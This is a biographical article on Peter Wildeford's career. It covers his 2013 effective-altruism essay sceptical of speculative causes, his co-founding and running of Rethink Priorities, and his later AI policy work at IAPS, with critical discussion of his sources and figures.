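# Peter Wildeford (formerly Peter Hurford): his career from effective altruism to Rethink Priorities, IAPS and AI policy

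## Early essays on effective altruism and work as a data scientist

Peter Wildeford is an American researcher, forecaster and AI policy advocate. After about five years as a data scientist, he co-founded the research organisation Rethink Priorities in 2018 with Marcus A. Davis, and the two ran it as co-CEOs. He later co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, and by April 2026 he was Head of Policy at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. He also writes The Power Law, a Substack newsletter. Until some time after 2018 he published as Peter Hurford. Forums now show his old posts under his new name, so a 2013 essay may appear under "Wildeford" while people disputing it elsewhere call him "Hurford".

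His first public writing was about effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. The movement was still young in 2013. According to Issa Rice's *Timeline of effective altruism*, its name dates from a vote in December 2011, when two groups chose to call their shared charity the Centre for Effective Altruism. Nobody had planned for the phrase to catch on more widely. Much of the movement's evidence came from GiveWell, which two former investment analysts founded in 2007. GiveWell investigates charities and recommends a few of them. A typical pick was the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which pays for bed nets.

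Members also argued about cause prioritisation, which means comparing problem areas, such as global health, animal welfare and AI risk, to decide where money and work do the most good. Some wanted to put existential risk first, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made the case in a 2003 paper, and Nick Beckstead made it again in his May 2013 doctoral thesis. They argued that so many people might live in the future that even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction could do more good than any number of bed nets. Philosophers later gave the name longtermism to the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority now.

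### The case against speculative causes

In the summer of 2013 Wildeford was living in Oxford, among people who held roughly that view. His answer to them is the best known of his early essays. Wildeford (2013), in *Why I'm skeptical about unproven causes (and you should be too)*, conceded a surprising amount at the start. He agreed that the far future matters most, "by far", and he agreed that people can influence it. He denied only that anyone can do so reliably. Speculative causes, in his usage, promise a very large benefit but offer little direct evidence that the work succeeds, and he counted reducing animal suffering among them as well as preventing extinction. (He had also posted an argument against eating meat, so this was hardly indifference to animals.)

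He began with how donors judge such causes. Nobody has measured the effect, so they rely on stories that sound right. One story was that exchange programmes between the US and China would build goodwill and so make nuclear war less likely. Another was that faster economic growth would leave people better equipped for whatever comes. The third concerned the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group. MIRI expected AI systems to start building better AI systems until one was far beyond human ability, so that everything would depend on whether that system was benevolent. According to this story, donors should therefore pay MIRI to write more papers.

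Stories about much simpler matters have also sounded right but proved wrong or doubtful. The Even Start Family Literacy Program taught literacy skills to parents and children together, and it had no effect on literacy. GiveWell once estimated that the charity VillageReach saved a life for under $1,000, but after investigating further, it was unsure whether VillageReach had any impact at all. Deworming was widely said to provide an extra year of healthy life for $3.41, but GiveWell found five errors in the spreadsheets behind that figure and arrived at $326.43, about 96 times as much.

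This is good evidence that cost-effectiveness estimates can be far too optimistic, but much weaker evidence for abandoning a cause. The Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, a deworming charity, still became one of GiveWell's top picks. In an early forum comment, Wildeford told another donor that, on the donor's own views, all the money for immediate impact should go to that charity or to Deworm the World. A cause can still be worth funding after its estimated cost-effectiveness falls a hundredfold if the first estimate was high enough, and supporters of existential-risk work believed theirs was.

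Wildeford had anticipated that reply. People had told him that the work would still be worth funding even if their estimates were off by a factor of 1,000. He pointed to Nate Silver's account of mortgage-backed securities before the financial crisis, where the estimated risk differed by a factor of 160,000 depending on whether one assumed that defaults were independent or moved together. If errors of five orders of magnitude happen in finance, which has data and feedback, a margin of three orders of magnitude is little reassurance in a field that has neither.

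He made a similar point about experts. The psychologist James Shanteau had found that experts do well when they judge static things and get feedback, and badly when they judge changing situations or human behaviour without it. Forecasts of the far future have all the features that make experts judge badly. Wildeford also didn't think that donors could avoid the problem by aiming at something broad, such as better education or better scientific norms. He agreed that these would help, but donors would still have to fund a particular organisation and consider its track record.

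Next came the biases that might inflate a donor's opinion of speculative work:

- optimism bias, the habit of expecting projects to turn out better than they do;
- control bias, an exaggerated sense of one's power over events;
- what he called "wow factor" bias, since saving the world is more exciting than a $2,500 bed-net success, and carried more status in his own circle;
- the conjunction fallacy, or misjudging the odds of a plan with many steps (ten independent steps with a 90% chance each all succeed only 35% of the time);
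- selection bias, because history remembers the attempts to shape the future that worked.

He acknowledged that other biases have the opposite effect, including scope neglect (failing to feel the difference between large and very large numbers) and ambiguity aversion (disliking unknown odds). He expected the inflating biases to be stronger because speculative work gets so little feedback to correct them. That is plausible, though he offered no measurement of either. The 35% figure is also a weaker objection than it seems, because a charity with a 35% chance of preventing extinction would be exceptionally cost-effective. Such a plan would look hopeless only if the odds at each step were worse (ten steps with a 50% chance each all succeed about once in a thousand tries) and the plan had no second route to success.

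### The lottery with no stated odds

The last argument was about decision theory, and Wildeford said he found the flaw hard to pinpoint. If a $2 ticket has a 50% chance of winning $100, one should obviously play. But he found the bet unappealing if all he knew was that the chance lay somewhere between 1 in 150 and 1 in 10, and he thought supporting speculative causes meant taking the same bet.

If the chance of winning is p, the expected result is 100p − 2 dollars, so the ticket breaks even at 1 in 50. On average, the player loses $1.33 at the bottom of the range and gains $8 at the top.

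The standard reply is that an unknown chance is still something one can average over. A player who has no idea where in the range the true chance lies can spread belief across it, work out the mean chance, and treat that as the odds. The answer then depends on how the player spreads belief:

| What the player believes about the chance | Average chance | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 in 150 | 0.67% | −$1.33 |
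| Exactly 1 in 10 | 10% | +$8.00 |
| Anything from 1 in 150 to 1 in 10, evenly spread | 5.33% | +$3.33 |
| Same range, evenly spread on a logarithmic scale | 3.45% | +$1.45 |
| From 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10, evenly spread on a logarithmic scale | 0.72% | −$1.28 |

So the lottery as he described it is a good bet, at least for someone who can easily afford to lose $2. Even a player who considers only the two extremes has reason to refuse only if the favourable one has less than a 1 in 7 chance of being true. His reluctance looks a lot like ambiguity aversion, which he had listed a few paragraphs earlier as a bias *against* speculative causes.

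One reader on LessWrong, the community blog where he also posted the essay, explained the feeling differently. The reader argued that somebody sets the odds of a real lottery to take players' money, so keeping them hidden suggests they are poor, but the same inference doesn't apply to unknown odds in nature, which nobody set for profit.

The last row of the table shows how he could rescue the point. If the range of uncertainty spans six orders of magnitude instead of just over one, most of the probability falls on very poor odds, and the same ticket loses money on average. His evidence about deworming and mortgage securities supported a range that wide. But this makes his case an ordinary expected-value argument with a pessimistic starting point. It also leaves the size of the prize open, and believers in existential risk thought it was much larger than $100.

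### Giving to learn, and what the critics said

Wildeford made one exception, for "giving to learn". A donation can buy information as well as results, and his arguments did not count against donating for that reason. He borrowed the idea of exploring and exploiting, which means looking at the options first and then putting resources into the best one found. He thought good chances to explore were rare, because many promising organisations measured their work too poorly for anyone to learn from them, and others already had all the money they could use. He therefore planned to go back to funding GiveWell's top charities, except where he would learn something about impact from a donation.

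*Why I'm skeptical about unproven causes (and you should be too)* drew long, mostly serious comments on LessWrong. One reader asked whether the failed social programmes it cited had been picked because their results were surprising, which would make them a poor guide to how often common sense fails. Another objected that existential risk was hardly a high-status cause compared with those of the Gates Foundation and the United Nations. Wildeford replied that he had meant status within the effective altruism and LessWrong communities, and agreed to edit the text.

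A third reader asked whether "speculative" covered climate change, political advocacy, or a donation to GiveWell in its first year. The GiveWell example is a problem for Wildeford's argument, which relied on GiveWell's later work, because GiveWell had no track record when it began.

The objection that seems hardest to answer came from a reader who accepted Wildeford's view that the far future matters most. On that view, donating to bed nets needs a far-future case too, and nobody had made one as carefully as MIRI's supporters had made theirs. Wildeford had already admitted that the long-term effect of a gift to a GiveWell charity was unclear. That left him with the near-term benefit, which is real and measurable but, by his own account, the smaller part of what counts.

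MIRI also had defenders. One donor said that he, too, preferred proven charities to vague long-term ones, but that AI was a specific problem with a deadline, because people seemed closer to building it than to working out how to give it human values. When someone else asked how anyone would know if MIRI were useless, a reply listed concrete signs. Its research might stall while outsiders made quick progress on the same questions, or academics might come to regard its staff as cranks for good mathematical reasons. Another suggestion was to give MIRI $150 million and wait 15 to 20 years, though the results would come too late to help a donor decide that year.

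Nate Soares of MIRI later discussed the essay while answering questions on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. He rejected the label, saying that companies and universities were already spending billions of dollars a year on making AI more capable, so work on making it safe was about as speculative as work on nuclear containment in 1942. He also thought Wildeford had chosen the wrong comparison, because people are bad at engineering social change but have a good record of building mathematical foundations when they try, as Alan Turing and Claude Shannon did. He added that mathematics gives quick feedback, since a proof either works or doesn't.

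Soares was right that this feedback is better than what most social programmes get, but it is only about the theorem, and Wildeford had been asking whether the theorem makes a catastrophe less likely. In the same thread, Wildeford said he regretted having talked so much about what was "unproven". He had meant to ask whether work has tight feedback loops and whether people approach it experimentally, and he thought MIRI met that description in some ways but not in others.

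His views had already changed considerably by then. In another LessWrong post from the summer of 2013, *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, he briefly asked what that estimate was based on and what would count as success. The post drew 146 comments. He also tried to specify how much evidence would "prove" a speculative cause.

Within weeks of the original essay, he published a list of things he had changed his mind about. He now thought that there was no fixed threshold of evidence and that looking for one had been a waste of time. He still thought people should calculate expected values, as long as they assumed that the first estimate was much too high. He no longer wanted to give to AMF, and planned instead to put all his donations into finding out what works, saving the money until a good opportunity came up. He was also more willing to fund speculative groups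 just to keep them operating, because ordinary work produces more information than he had realised.

This position is better than the one in the essay. It drops most of the claim in the title but keeps the demand for measurement. The original essay still circulated, and in October 2024 a reader, Spencer Ericson, asked in a comment when and why Wildeford, who by then ran IAPS, had come to support existential-risk work.

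### Other writing and the first survey

The rest of his early posts dealt with the practical side of being a donor. He explained earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary, and described where his own donations went. He also wrote "Giving now currently seems to beat giving later", a view that fits poorly with his decision that August to save.

He applied the distinction between exploring and exploiting when he commented on other people's giving. He told a donor whose options included deworming to stop spreading money over many charities. He said that someone who wants immediate impact should give everything to the best option, and someone who wants to learn should give everything to the group they would learn the most from. He saw no reason to split the money between two groups that served the same purpose.

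He also helped with the first survey of the effective altruism movement. Tom Ash, who had commented on his 2013 essay, announced the survey in May 2014. The results came out in March 2015, and the *Timeline of effective altruism* lists Wildeford as the author of the post that reported and analysed them. The survey was repeated regularly, and he later managed the survey department, among others, at Rethink Priorities.

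### Data science and a vaccination charity

Wildeford earned his living as a data scientist. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer thread from 2023, he said he had spent five years doing this work in industry. His personal website, still under the name Hurford, lists the machine-learning software company DataRobot, the online lender Avant and the car insurer Clearcover among his employers. He describes using machine learning to catch fraud, reduce insurance risk, improve healthcare outcomes, and predict sports results and elections.

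On his website, Wildeford also reports a "Triple Master" rank on Kaggle, a site that runs data science competitions, and finishes in the top 1% of five contests. These self-reported results have a clear meaning because entrants predict answers that the organisers keep hidden, and the site ranks everyone by accuracy.

The other project of these years was a charity, though Wildeford's role in it is less clear. In *Five Years of Rethink Priorities*, Wildeford and Davis recall that in 2017 they had been "co-founding an organization" that sent text messages to new parents in India, reminding them to have their children vaccinated. They don't name the organization, but the description fits Charity Science Health, which GiveWell (2017) described as developing text-message reminders for people in India caring for infants up to a year old. Davis's biography in Rethink Priorities' *Our Team* calls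 him a co-founder of Charity Science Health and mentions his technical work there. Wildeford's biography on the same page doesn't mention the charity, only his five years in industry. GiveWell's *A conversation with Joey Savoie, July 20, 2016* (2016) also lists Savoie as a co-founder.

The charity's name is fairly certain, and Davis's role in it is clear. Wildeford's claim to be a co-founder is based on the word "we" in a retrospective he wrote with Davis. He may well have helped start the charity alongside his day job, but none of these accounts includes a specific post or task for him there.

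The charity's history would have made a decent example for the 2013 essay. GiveWell found only limited evidence that text reminders got more children vaccinated in developing countries, even though they are cheap and it seems obvious that they would work. It recommended $200,000 in 2016 to fund the first year, and a second grant in 2017, aiming to find out whether the charity could become a top charity. In May 2019 it gave up on that aim and recommended a final $214,425 to keep the charity going while it looked for other funders (GiveWell, 2019).

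Charity Science Health later merged with Suvita, a younger group doing similar work, according to GiveWell's *Suvita* (2023), which considers a grant that would roughly triple Suvita's budget. In *Marcus Davis*, a short profile on the movement's website, Davis says Suvita has now sent 40 million reminders and reaches about 1% of the world's newborns. He thinks it is "likely saving hundreds of lives each year".

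By then the two men had left vaccination reminders to others. In 2017 they had decided they could do more good by working out which causes and programmes deserved funding.

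## Building and running Rethink Priorities, 2018 to 2024

Animals were a large part of the reason. Wildeford and Davis recall that they had no doubt that farmed and wild animal welfare was important, but they didn't know which ways of helping animals worked. They were also interested in hits-based giving, which means backing long shots in the hope that a few big successes make up for the failures, but they couldn't see how to compare such bets with the more certain results of GiveWell's top charities. Global health had plenty of evidence and good methods for using it, and they wanted to apply those methods to neglected causes, such as animal welfare and the risks from new technologies like AI.

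This was close to the "giving to learn" that Wildeford's 2013 essay had allowed, except that he would now be gathering the evidence himself.

Rethink Priorities started in January 2018 as a project of Rethink Charity, a nonprofit co-founded by Wildeford that also ran the survey of the effective altruism movement. Davis worked full-time at Rethink Priorities, while Wildeford worked there part-time and kept his data science job in Chicago. Rethink Priorities had to raise Wildeford's salary before he could go full-time, and it told forum readers in a question session that it had raised half. He went full-time in March 2020, which Rethink Priorities said was possible because of support from donors.

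### The launch principles and the promise to close

In *Announcing Rethink Priorities*, Hurford and Davis (2018) listed eight principles. They would publish short pieces often and try to get from first research to first publication in about a month. They would look for questions on which progress seemed possible, produce new findings as well as summaries, and connect each piece to the bigger picture. They preferred finding overlooked opportunities to refining ranked lists of known ones, since they doubted they could convince anyone of the single best cause. They would also track what their research changed. They committed to a six-month test phase, and to closing completely if the work had no discernible impact within the first year.

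One early commenter doubted that they were the right people, writing that prioritisation research is difficult and that Wildeford had no track record in it like that of the Global Priorities Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute, two research centres at Oxford. Someone from the project replied, with a winking smiley, that they needed a moment to establish one.

They began with vaccines, partly to learn how cost-effectiveness estimates go wrong. They estimated that a typical vaccine takes 29 years and about $960 million to develop, and that developing and distributing one costs between $18 and $7,000 for each year of healthy life gained. The work made them far more wary of such estimates. They concluded that making an estimate ten times worse, as people often do to be conservative, isn't enough. Wildeford had drawn much the same lesson from GiveWell's deworming spreadsheet in 2013,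 but this time he had helped build the estimate.

By 2023 the founders had given up the principles about speed they had followed in 2018 and 2019. At first nobody relied on their work, so mistakes did little harm. Later, decisions worth millions of dollars depended on their answers, and they preferred to take longer and be more certain. They had also relaxed their preference for unexplored questions, which had suited a small team with few specialists, because a larger staff could add something on better-studied subjects too. They no longer felt bound to make every piece part of a long sequence, because some research leads nowhere and other projects become more important.

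The promise to close is harder for outsiders to assess. The launch post set no threshold for "discernible" impact, the founders were the judges, and by their own account they published less about their impact than they had meant to. Writing it up took a lot of their time, and donors were usually less willing to pay for that than for more research. The founders say the principle still holds, although they now consider complete closure very unlikely and think they would sooner move resources between departments.

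### Growth and kinds of work

By Rethink Priorities' own count, its staff grew from two people to ten in 2019 and to 28 in 2021, when it reported spending about $2.1 million. By mid-2023 it had 70 core staff, 30 contractors and another 25 people working for projects it sponsored. Few groups in the movement had more than 20 people. Wildeford attributed the difference to working on several causes, which opened up several sources of funding, and to hiring remotely from the start and taking chances on junior researchers. He also wanted a big organisation. On his forum profile, he said his goal was to employ many well-qualified researchers "scalably".

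Much of the research was for paying clients. The global health team had written 23 commissioned reports by 2023, most of them for Open Philanthropy, one of the movement's largest funders. Other projects came from the organisation's own research agenda. Besides running the effective altruism survey, the survey department helped more than a dozen groups with their messages, advertising and data.

A separate team offered fiscal sponsorship, in which an established nonprofit provides a project's legal home, accounts and administration. According to Rethink Priorities, the project's founders paid a fee and kept control of their decisions. In return, they could use Rethink Priorities' tax-exempt status, and its staff could handle payroll, hiring, contracts and visas. Rethink Priorities itself still had a fiscal sponsor, Rethink Charity, in 2019. The team's sponsored projects included Epoch, which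 studies trends in AI and forecasts its development, and Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch credited the team with freeing hundreds of hours of work, though his praise appeared in an appeal for new projects to sponsor.

Rethink Priorities announced a programme in 2022 to incubate new groups internally, and planned for each project to end or become independent. One was Condor Camp, a training programme for Brazilian university students, whose first retreat had 13 participants. By the end of 2023 it was listed as a sponsored project. Wildeford said that sponsored projects covered the cost of sponsorship from their own budgets, whereas incubation needed donations. He expected to spend roughly $900,000 in 2024 on incubating groups focused on existential risk and $150,000 on groups focused on animals.

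### Invertebrate welfare

The research on invertebrates best shows what the founders had in mind in 2017. Between May 2018 and June 2019, a team of four looked for evidence of sentience, the capacity to feel things such as pleasure and pain, in 18 groups of organisms. They searched the scientific literature for 53 features that might indicate it, such as learning from context, using tools and responding to painkillers. The groups included cows and chickens for comparison, and plants and bacteria to check how often the same features appear in organisms that hardly anyone believes are conscious.

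Rethink Priorities then argued for treating invertebrate welfare as a cause. More than 99.9% of animals are invertebrates, and animal advocates in the movement were spending less than 1% of their money on them. Even a modest chance that some large groups can suffer therefore implies a great deal of possible suffering. This resembles the argument about future generations that Wildeford had resisted in 2013, but Rethink Priorities was asking for much less. Nobody knew which invertebrates were sentient or what would help them, so the cause could use only a modest amount of money, mostly for more research.

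The team could not agree on whether to publish probabilities. Two members were in favour and two against, according to Waldhorn, Davis and colleagues, and they compromised on an unofficial opinion piece, *Opinion: estimating invertebrate sentience*, in which each gave a personal view. Daniela Waldhorn ranked the organisms in words, from "very probably yes" to "very probably no". Jason Schukraft declined to give estimates. The two founders gave numbers, and the piece as Rethink Priorities published it includes these:

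| Organism | Wildeford before the project (reconstructed) | Wildeford after | Davis's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit flies | 10% | 30% | 5% to 50% |
| Sea hares (a kind of sea slug) | 5% | 5% | about 0.001% to 5% |
| Moon jellyfish | 5% | under 3% | about 0% to under 1% |
| *C. elegans* (a roundworm) | under 5% | under 2% | about 0% to under 1% |
| Plants | under 5% | under 1% | about 0% to 0.000001% |

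Wildeford, still writing as Hurford, had come to think that many invertebrates were much more likely to be conscious than he had previously thought. Their behaviour was more sophisticated than he had expected, and he struggled to name anything cows and chickens do that honeybees don't. He gave particular weight to learning from others, flexible tool use, play, and a nervous system that brings information together in one place, and less weight than before to the number of neurons.

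He weighed all this against the likelihood that scientists prefer to publish startling results, and the possibility that a future theory of consciousness will suggest that behaviour is poor evidence. He also kept some of his old intuition that these animals are simple.

Schukraft objected to publishing figures for three reasons. He thought an estimate for one species of fruit fly was little use to someone making decisions about insects in general, especially without knowing how much an insect's experience matters compared with a bird's. He also thought readers would remember the number and forget the caveats, and that biologists, whose help the field needed, might take the organisation less seriously. Wildeford replied, in effect, that readers deserved the clearest possible account of where he stood, and that numbers make disagreements more precise. Davis published his own figures but warned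 that putting them straight into a cost-effectiveness calculation was "probably foolhardy".

The figures in Wildeford's "before" column are the weakest. He admitted that he hadn't recorded his probabilities at the start and had tried to reconstruct them afterwards, so the threefold rise for fruit flies depends on his memory. Schukraft, despite his doubts about publication, thought everyone working on the subject should write down their estimates at regular intervals, which would have avoided the problem.

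The organisation later addressed the gap that Schukraft had pointed out through its Moral Weight Project, which compared how intensely different species might feel things so that funders could weigh helping one against helping another. The organisation also helped create some of the movement's first groups working on invertebrates. Wildeford said in 2023 that the research had led to grants that probably wouldn't have happened otherwise, "but only after three years of work".

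In the same session he said he doubted that shrimp or insect work was more cost-effective than The Humane League, an established animal charity, among the opportunities readily available. He said some people had concluded from the moral weight research that donors should give to insects first, a conclusion he did not draw himself.

### Two chief executives

Wildeford and Davis ran the organisation as equals and divided it by subject. By mid-2023, Davis oversaw global health and development, animal welfare, and the new Worldview Investigations team, which studied how to compare causes. Wildeford was responsible for AI governance, surveys and data analysis, and existential security, which by then meant incubating AI-related projects.

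He said that Davis made the organisation more deliberate and careful but risked going too slowly, while he himself made it more visionary but risked chaos. They had discussed several times whether one of them should become sole CEO, but it had never made sense to them. He was unsure about recommending that others share the role, and thought most organisations should avoid it. He thought it could work where two founders have an equal claim to the job and both want it, provided that they balance each other and divide the responsibilities clearly.

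*September-December 2021* (Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2022) announced that he had also become a manager of the EA Infrastructure Fund, which pays for things that build up the movement, such as student groups and donation websites. From September to December 2021, the fund made 68 grants, worth about $2.4 million in total. He could evaluate any application, but his colleagues particularly wanted his knowledge of global health and animal welfare because the other managers leaned towards longtermism. EA Funds has also listed him as an adviser.

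### What a piece of research cost

The most popular question in the July 2023 session was about value for money. James Özden, a forum member, had counted 32 publications in 2022 and guessed that another 32 pieces had stayed private. He divided the $10.7 million that Rethink Priorities had raised that year by 64 and got about $167,000 per piece of research. That seemed like a lot to him, although he thought some of the projects were worth more.

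Wildeford replied that most of the $10.7 million was for 2023, and that core spending in 2022 had been about $6.8 million. He roughly guessed that the staff had produced over 100 pieces of work, fewer than half of them published. Some of the unpublished pieces were confidential, and others were meant for publication, but the clients hadn't paid for the extra work. He estimated that a typical short project cost $20,000 to $40,000 and a typical in-depth one $70,000 to $100,000.

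When asked how much of the money went to research itself, he said adding one researcher for a year cost about $174,000: $87,000 in salary, $28,000 in other employment costs such as taxes and benefits, $31,000 for operations and $28,000 for management. At that rate, the cost of an in-depth project would cover about five to seven months of one researcher's time.

He was right about Özden's total, which was money raised and not money spent. The number of pieces is less certain. Kieran Greig, the organisation's chief strategy analyst, had given a different count in November 2022. Posting as kierangreig (2022), in *Rethink Priorities’ 2022 Impact, 2023 Strategy, and Funding Gaps*, he expected spending of about $7.5 million for the year and counted about 60 pieces, a third of them done as consultancy. The cost per piece depends heavily on which count one uses:

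| Whose figures | Money | Pieces | Cost per piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Özden | $10.7 million raised | 64 | $167,000 |
| Greig, November 2022 | about $7.5 million spent | about 60 | about $125,000 |
| Wildeford, July 2023 | about $6.8 million spent | over 100 | under $68,000 |

The two spending figures may differ only because Wildeford left out special projects. The gap between 60 pieces and 100 is larger, and could come from counting small internal reports, some of which took two weeks or less. Readers couldn't check this because most of the work was private.

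Wildeford thought the exercise was a mistake. He called outputs a "vanity metric", because a two-week memo and a year-long study each count as one, and because much of the benefit comes from talking to clients after the report is finished. The objection is fair, but it leaves open what to measure instead. When another reader, Nathan Young, asked how much funding the research had informed, Wildeford listed many difficulties. For example, the organisation never made the final decision on a grant, and it sometimes advised against making one. He said he didn't have an answer, but his colleagues were working on a figure.

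His numbers are therefore a good guide to what a researcher costs, and based on them, $167,000 per piece looks too high, but they don't show whether the research was worth the money. Özden had also asked whether the organisation weighed a project's likely value against its cost before starting it, and Wildeford's reply didn't address that.

### Following the money

Donors had considerable influence over what Rethink Priorities worked on. When another reader asked about this, Wildeford said that the organisation, like nearly any other, had to "follow the money", because donors had restricted so much of its funding to particular subjects. He saw some benefit in this, as an independent check on his own priorities. But he thought donors' priorities were unlikely to be the best ones, and he worried that they would influence the organisation's work more than its own assessment of impact would justify.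 So he was trying to raise more unrestricted money.

It is an awkward position for a group that set out to discover which causes deserve funding. Wildeford's defence was that starting good research teams in several causes had proved easier than working out which cause was best. He added that restricted money couldn't move to other causes, so accepting it took little away from them. Sebastian Schmidt, who had asked about this, pointed out that all of Wildeford's reasons favoured working on many causes. But Wildeford had just decided to put nearly all the organisation's longtermist work into AI, so he evidently saw some merit in the arguments for concentrating too.

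The founders were frank about projects that had failed, and named three:

- PriorityWiki, started in 2018, was meant to collect existing research on priorities. It needed a large volunteer effort that they were badly placed to organise, and they weren't sure it would have been valuable even if it had worked.
- Rethink Grants, a 2019 project with Rethink Charity, publicly assessed whether a group called Donational deserved funding. The founders still thought the calculations rigorous, "perhaps even overdone", but hardly anyone wanted them.
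- A series on health economics, begun in 2020, stopped when the one staff member with the necessary expertise left.

Wildeford and Davis considered their biggest early mistake to be starting projects, such as Rethink Grants, without a credible plan for who would use the results and how to reach them. They also conceded that they hadn't put enough into measuring their own work, after Wildeford had criticised other charities in 2013 for measuring theirs poorly. They wished they had set up better project management before the rapid hiring of 2022. Staff surveys suggested that morale slipped somewhat after the hiring but was still high. In 2023 their main constraint was money.

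### Davis becomes sole CEO

Rethink Priorities (2024) announced on 17 July 2024 that Davis was now its only CEO. It said the decision followed discussions about the organisation's opportunities for growth, Wildeford's expertise and interests, and developments in AI. Wildeford said the change would let him concentrate on the areas where he felt best suited to have an impact. Nikolai Vetr, the president of the board, said the new structure reflected the organisation's recent growth. Staff numbers do not clearly show growth over the previous year. Rethink Priorities reported more than 60 staff in the announcement, compared with 70 core staff in mid-2023, though the two counts may not cover the same people.

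Wildeford's interests probably explain more. A year earlier, all three of his departments were working mainly on AI, while Davis oversaw the causes the organisation had started with. Wildeford thought two CEOs needed a clear division of responsibility, and that division also made it easier for one of them to leave the job. Wildeford stayed at Rethink Priorities to work on AI projects and remained Chief Advisory Executive of IAPS, which Rethink Priorities sponsored.

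## From an AI research team to IAPS and the AI Policy Network

IAPS had begun as a department of Rethink Priorities, which started research in early 2022 on AI governance, meaning the laws, company practices and international agreements that might keep AI safe. The early work was fairly abstract. Staff studied how large language models spread from one developer to others, ran a survey on which goals the field should pursue, and organised a conference on strategy and policy for existential risk from AI.

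By June 2023 the team had 11 staff and worked on four subjects: compute governance (influencing AI through the chips it runs on), China, safety practices at AI companies, and US regulation. Michael Aird, who co-led the team, wrote most of its update, *RP's AI Governance and Strategy team* (2023), with Acharya and other colleagues. They explained that governments and the public had become interested in AI faster than the team had expected. Long strategic studies now went out of date quickly, and officials wanted more help than the staff could give. So the team turned to short pieces and briefings, and paid more attention to governments and less to companies. It also planned to spend somewhat more time promoting particular proposals, though still less than it spent working out which proposals were best.

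Rethink Priorities put nearly all its longtermist work into AI that year. Wildeford, who oversaw the AI team as co-CEO, said in July 2023 that the organisation judged AI risk unusually large and urgent, even compared with other existential risks. This left nobody there working on how civilisation might withstand other disasters. Staff had previously looked into refuges and ultraviolet light against airborne disease as part of that work. He said they would revisit the decision in later years, and that other people should feel free to keep working on other risks.

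His own donations followed the same priorities. When a forum member asked him for the best place to give outside Rethink Priorities, he ranked three AI policy groups first. He put the Centre for Long-Term Resilience at the top because he thought it was well placed to influence the British government before its AI summit. The Future Society came second, for its work on the European Union's AI Act. The Centre for the Governance of AI came third. He thought it might do the best work of any AI policy group, including his own, but he doubted that it needed the money as much. He gave The Humane League, an animal charity, an "honorable mention". He donated $1,000 to each of the four, and warned that he had written the list off the cuff and knew very little about technical safety research.

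Wildeford's work on AI policy contrasted with his 2013 post *Why I'm skeptical about unproven causes (and you should be too)*, which argued for proven charities. In October 2024, Spencer Ericson asked under the post what had changed Wildeford's mind, and two years later the question still had no reply.

His remarks in 2023 explain part of the change. He had come to see the threat as urgent, and he thought the field was surprisingly short of money, which he had not thought a year earlier. His first two choices were also working towards a summit and a law, so a donor could find out fairly soon whether they had made progress. A research paper about a distant superintelligence would give less of the tight feedback he had wanted in 2013. This is a guess about his reasoning, however. A law can also pass without making a catastrophe less likely.

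### The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy

Rethink Priorities' *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* announced the team's new identity as a think tank. The institute probably launched in late 2023, since the undated announcement on its site mentions plans for 2024. IAPS calls Wildeford a co-founder, but the announcement doesn't name the other co-founders.

According to IAPS's *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, the institute wanted to reduce the risks of advanced AI by researching concrete recommendations and helping people in the field coordinate and find talent. It started with teams on AI regulation, compute governance, and international governance and China. It later focused mainly on compute policy, international governance and "frontier security", which includes protecting the most advanced AI systems from theft and misuse.

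IAPS was not yet a separate legal body. IAPS's *Governance, history, independence, funding* explains that Rethink Priorities was its fiscal sponsor, ran its operations and held it accountable through the Rethink Priorities board. Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a funder that Rethink Priorities already knew well. Open Philanthropy's *Institute for AI Policy & Strategy General Support* records a grant of $2,916,898, apparently from January 2024, for salaries and other running costs. Its *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy General Support (April 2024)* (2024) records another $828,049, for a total of about $3.7 million.

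Open Philanthropy's role in AI policy was already controversial. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* criticised it for paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The article alleged that the fellows were pushing catastrophic risk to the top of the agenda, possibly at the expense of other problems and to the benefit of AI companies with ties to the network.

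The criticism was about those fellows, but a version of it could apply to any policy group with the same funder. IAPS's policy is to take no money from for-profit organisations, or from anyone else it believes might compromise its judgement. This rules out direct payments from AI companies but does much less to limit dependence on one large foundation. Wildeford himself had worried in 2023 about donors steering Rethink Priorities' work.

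IAPS published eight major reports in 2025, according to its review of the year. In one, it collected evidence that smugglers were taking large numbers of AI chips into China despite US export controls, and recommended ways to tighten them. Erich Grunewald was already investigating the same problem for the Rethink Priorities team in June 2023. In another report, IAPS proposed "differential access", deciding who can use AI's most advanced hacking abilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. A third was a guide to governing AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals with little supervision.

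The institute says the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, drew on its research into location verification, a way to check where a chip is. It says a second bill, Stop Stealing Our Chips, used its research on a whistleblower programme at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. It also sees its recommendations in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

The organisation making these claims has an interest in getting the credit, and other groups may have proposed the same things. But the claims are specific enough that an outsider can compare the research with the text of the bills.

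It is hard to tell how much of this was his work. The review credits the institute's researchers as a group, and mentions Wildeford only for discussing AGI on *The Daily Show* with Ronny Chieng. His first title, from the founding, was Chief Advisory Executive, which he used when the institute hired Jenny Marron as Director of Policy and Engagement in October 2024. In IAPS's *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Welcomes Jennifer Marron as Director*, he described the institute's goal as promoting "safety, security, innovation, and American competitiveness". Innovation and competitiveness were not part of the mission at launch, and were probably more persuasive in Washington than existential risk.

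Marron became Executive Director in the second half of 2025, and Wildeford became Chief Strategy Officer. According to IAPS's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron as Executive Director*, he was to be responsible for long-term vision and research priorities. Zoe Williams, who had worked on company safety practices in the 2023 team, took over daily operations as Managing Director.

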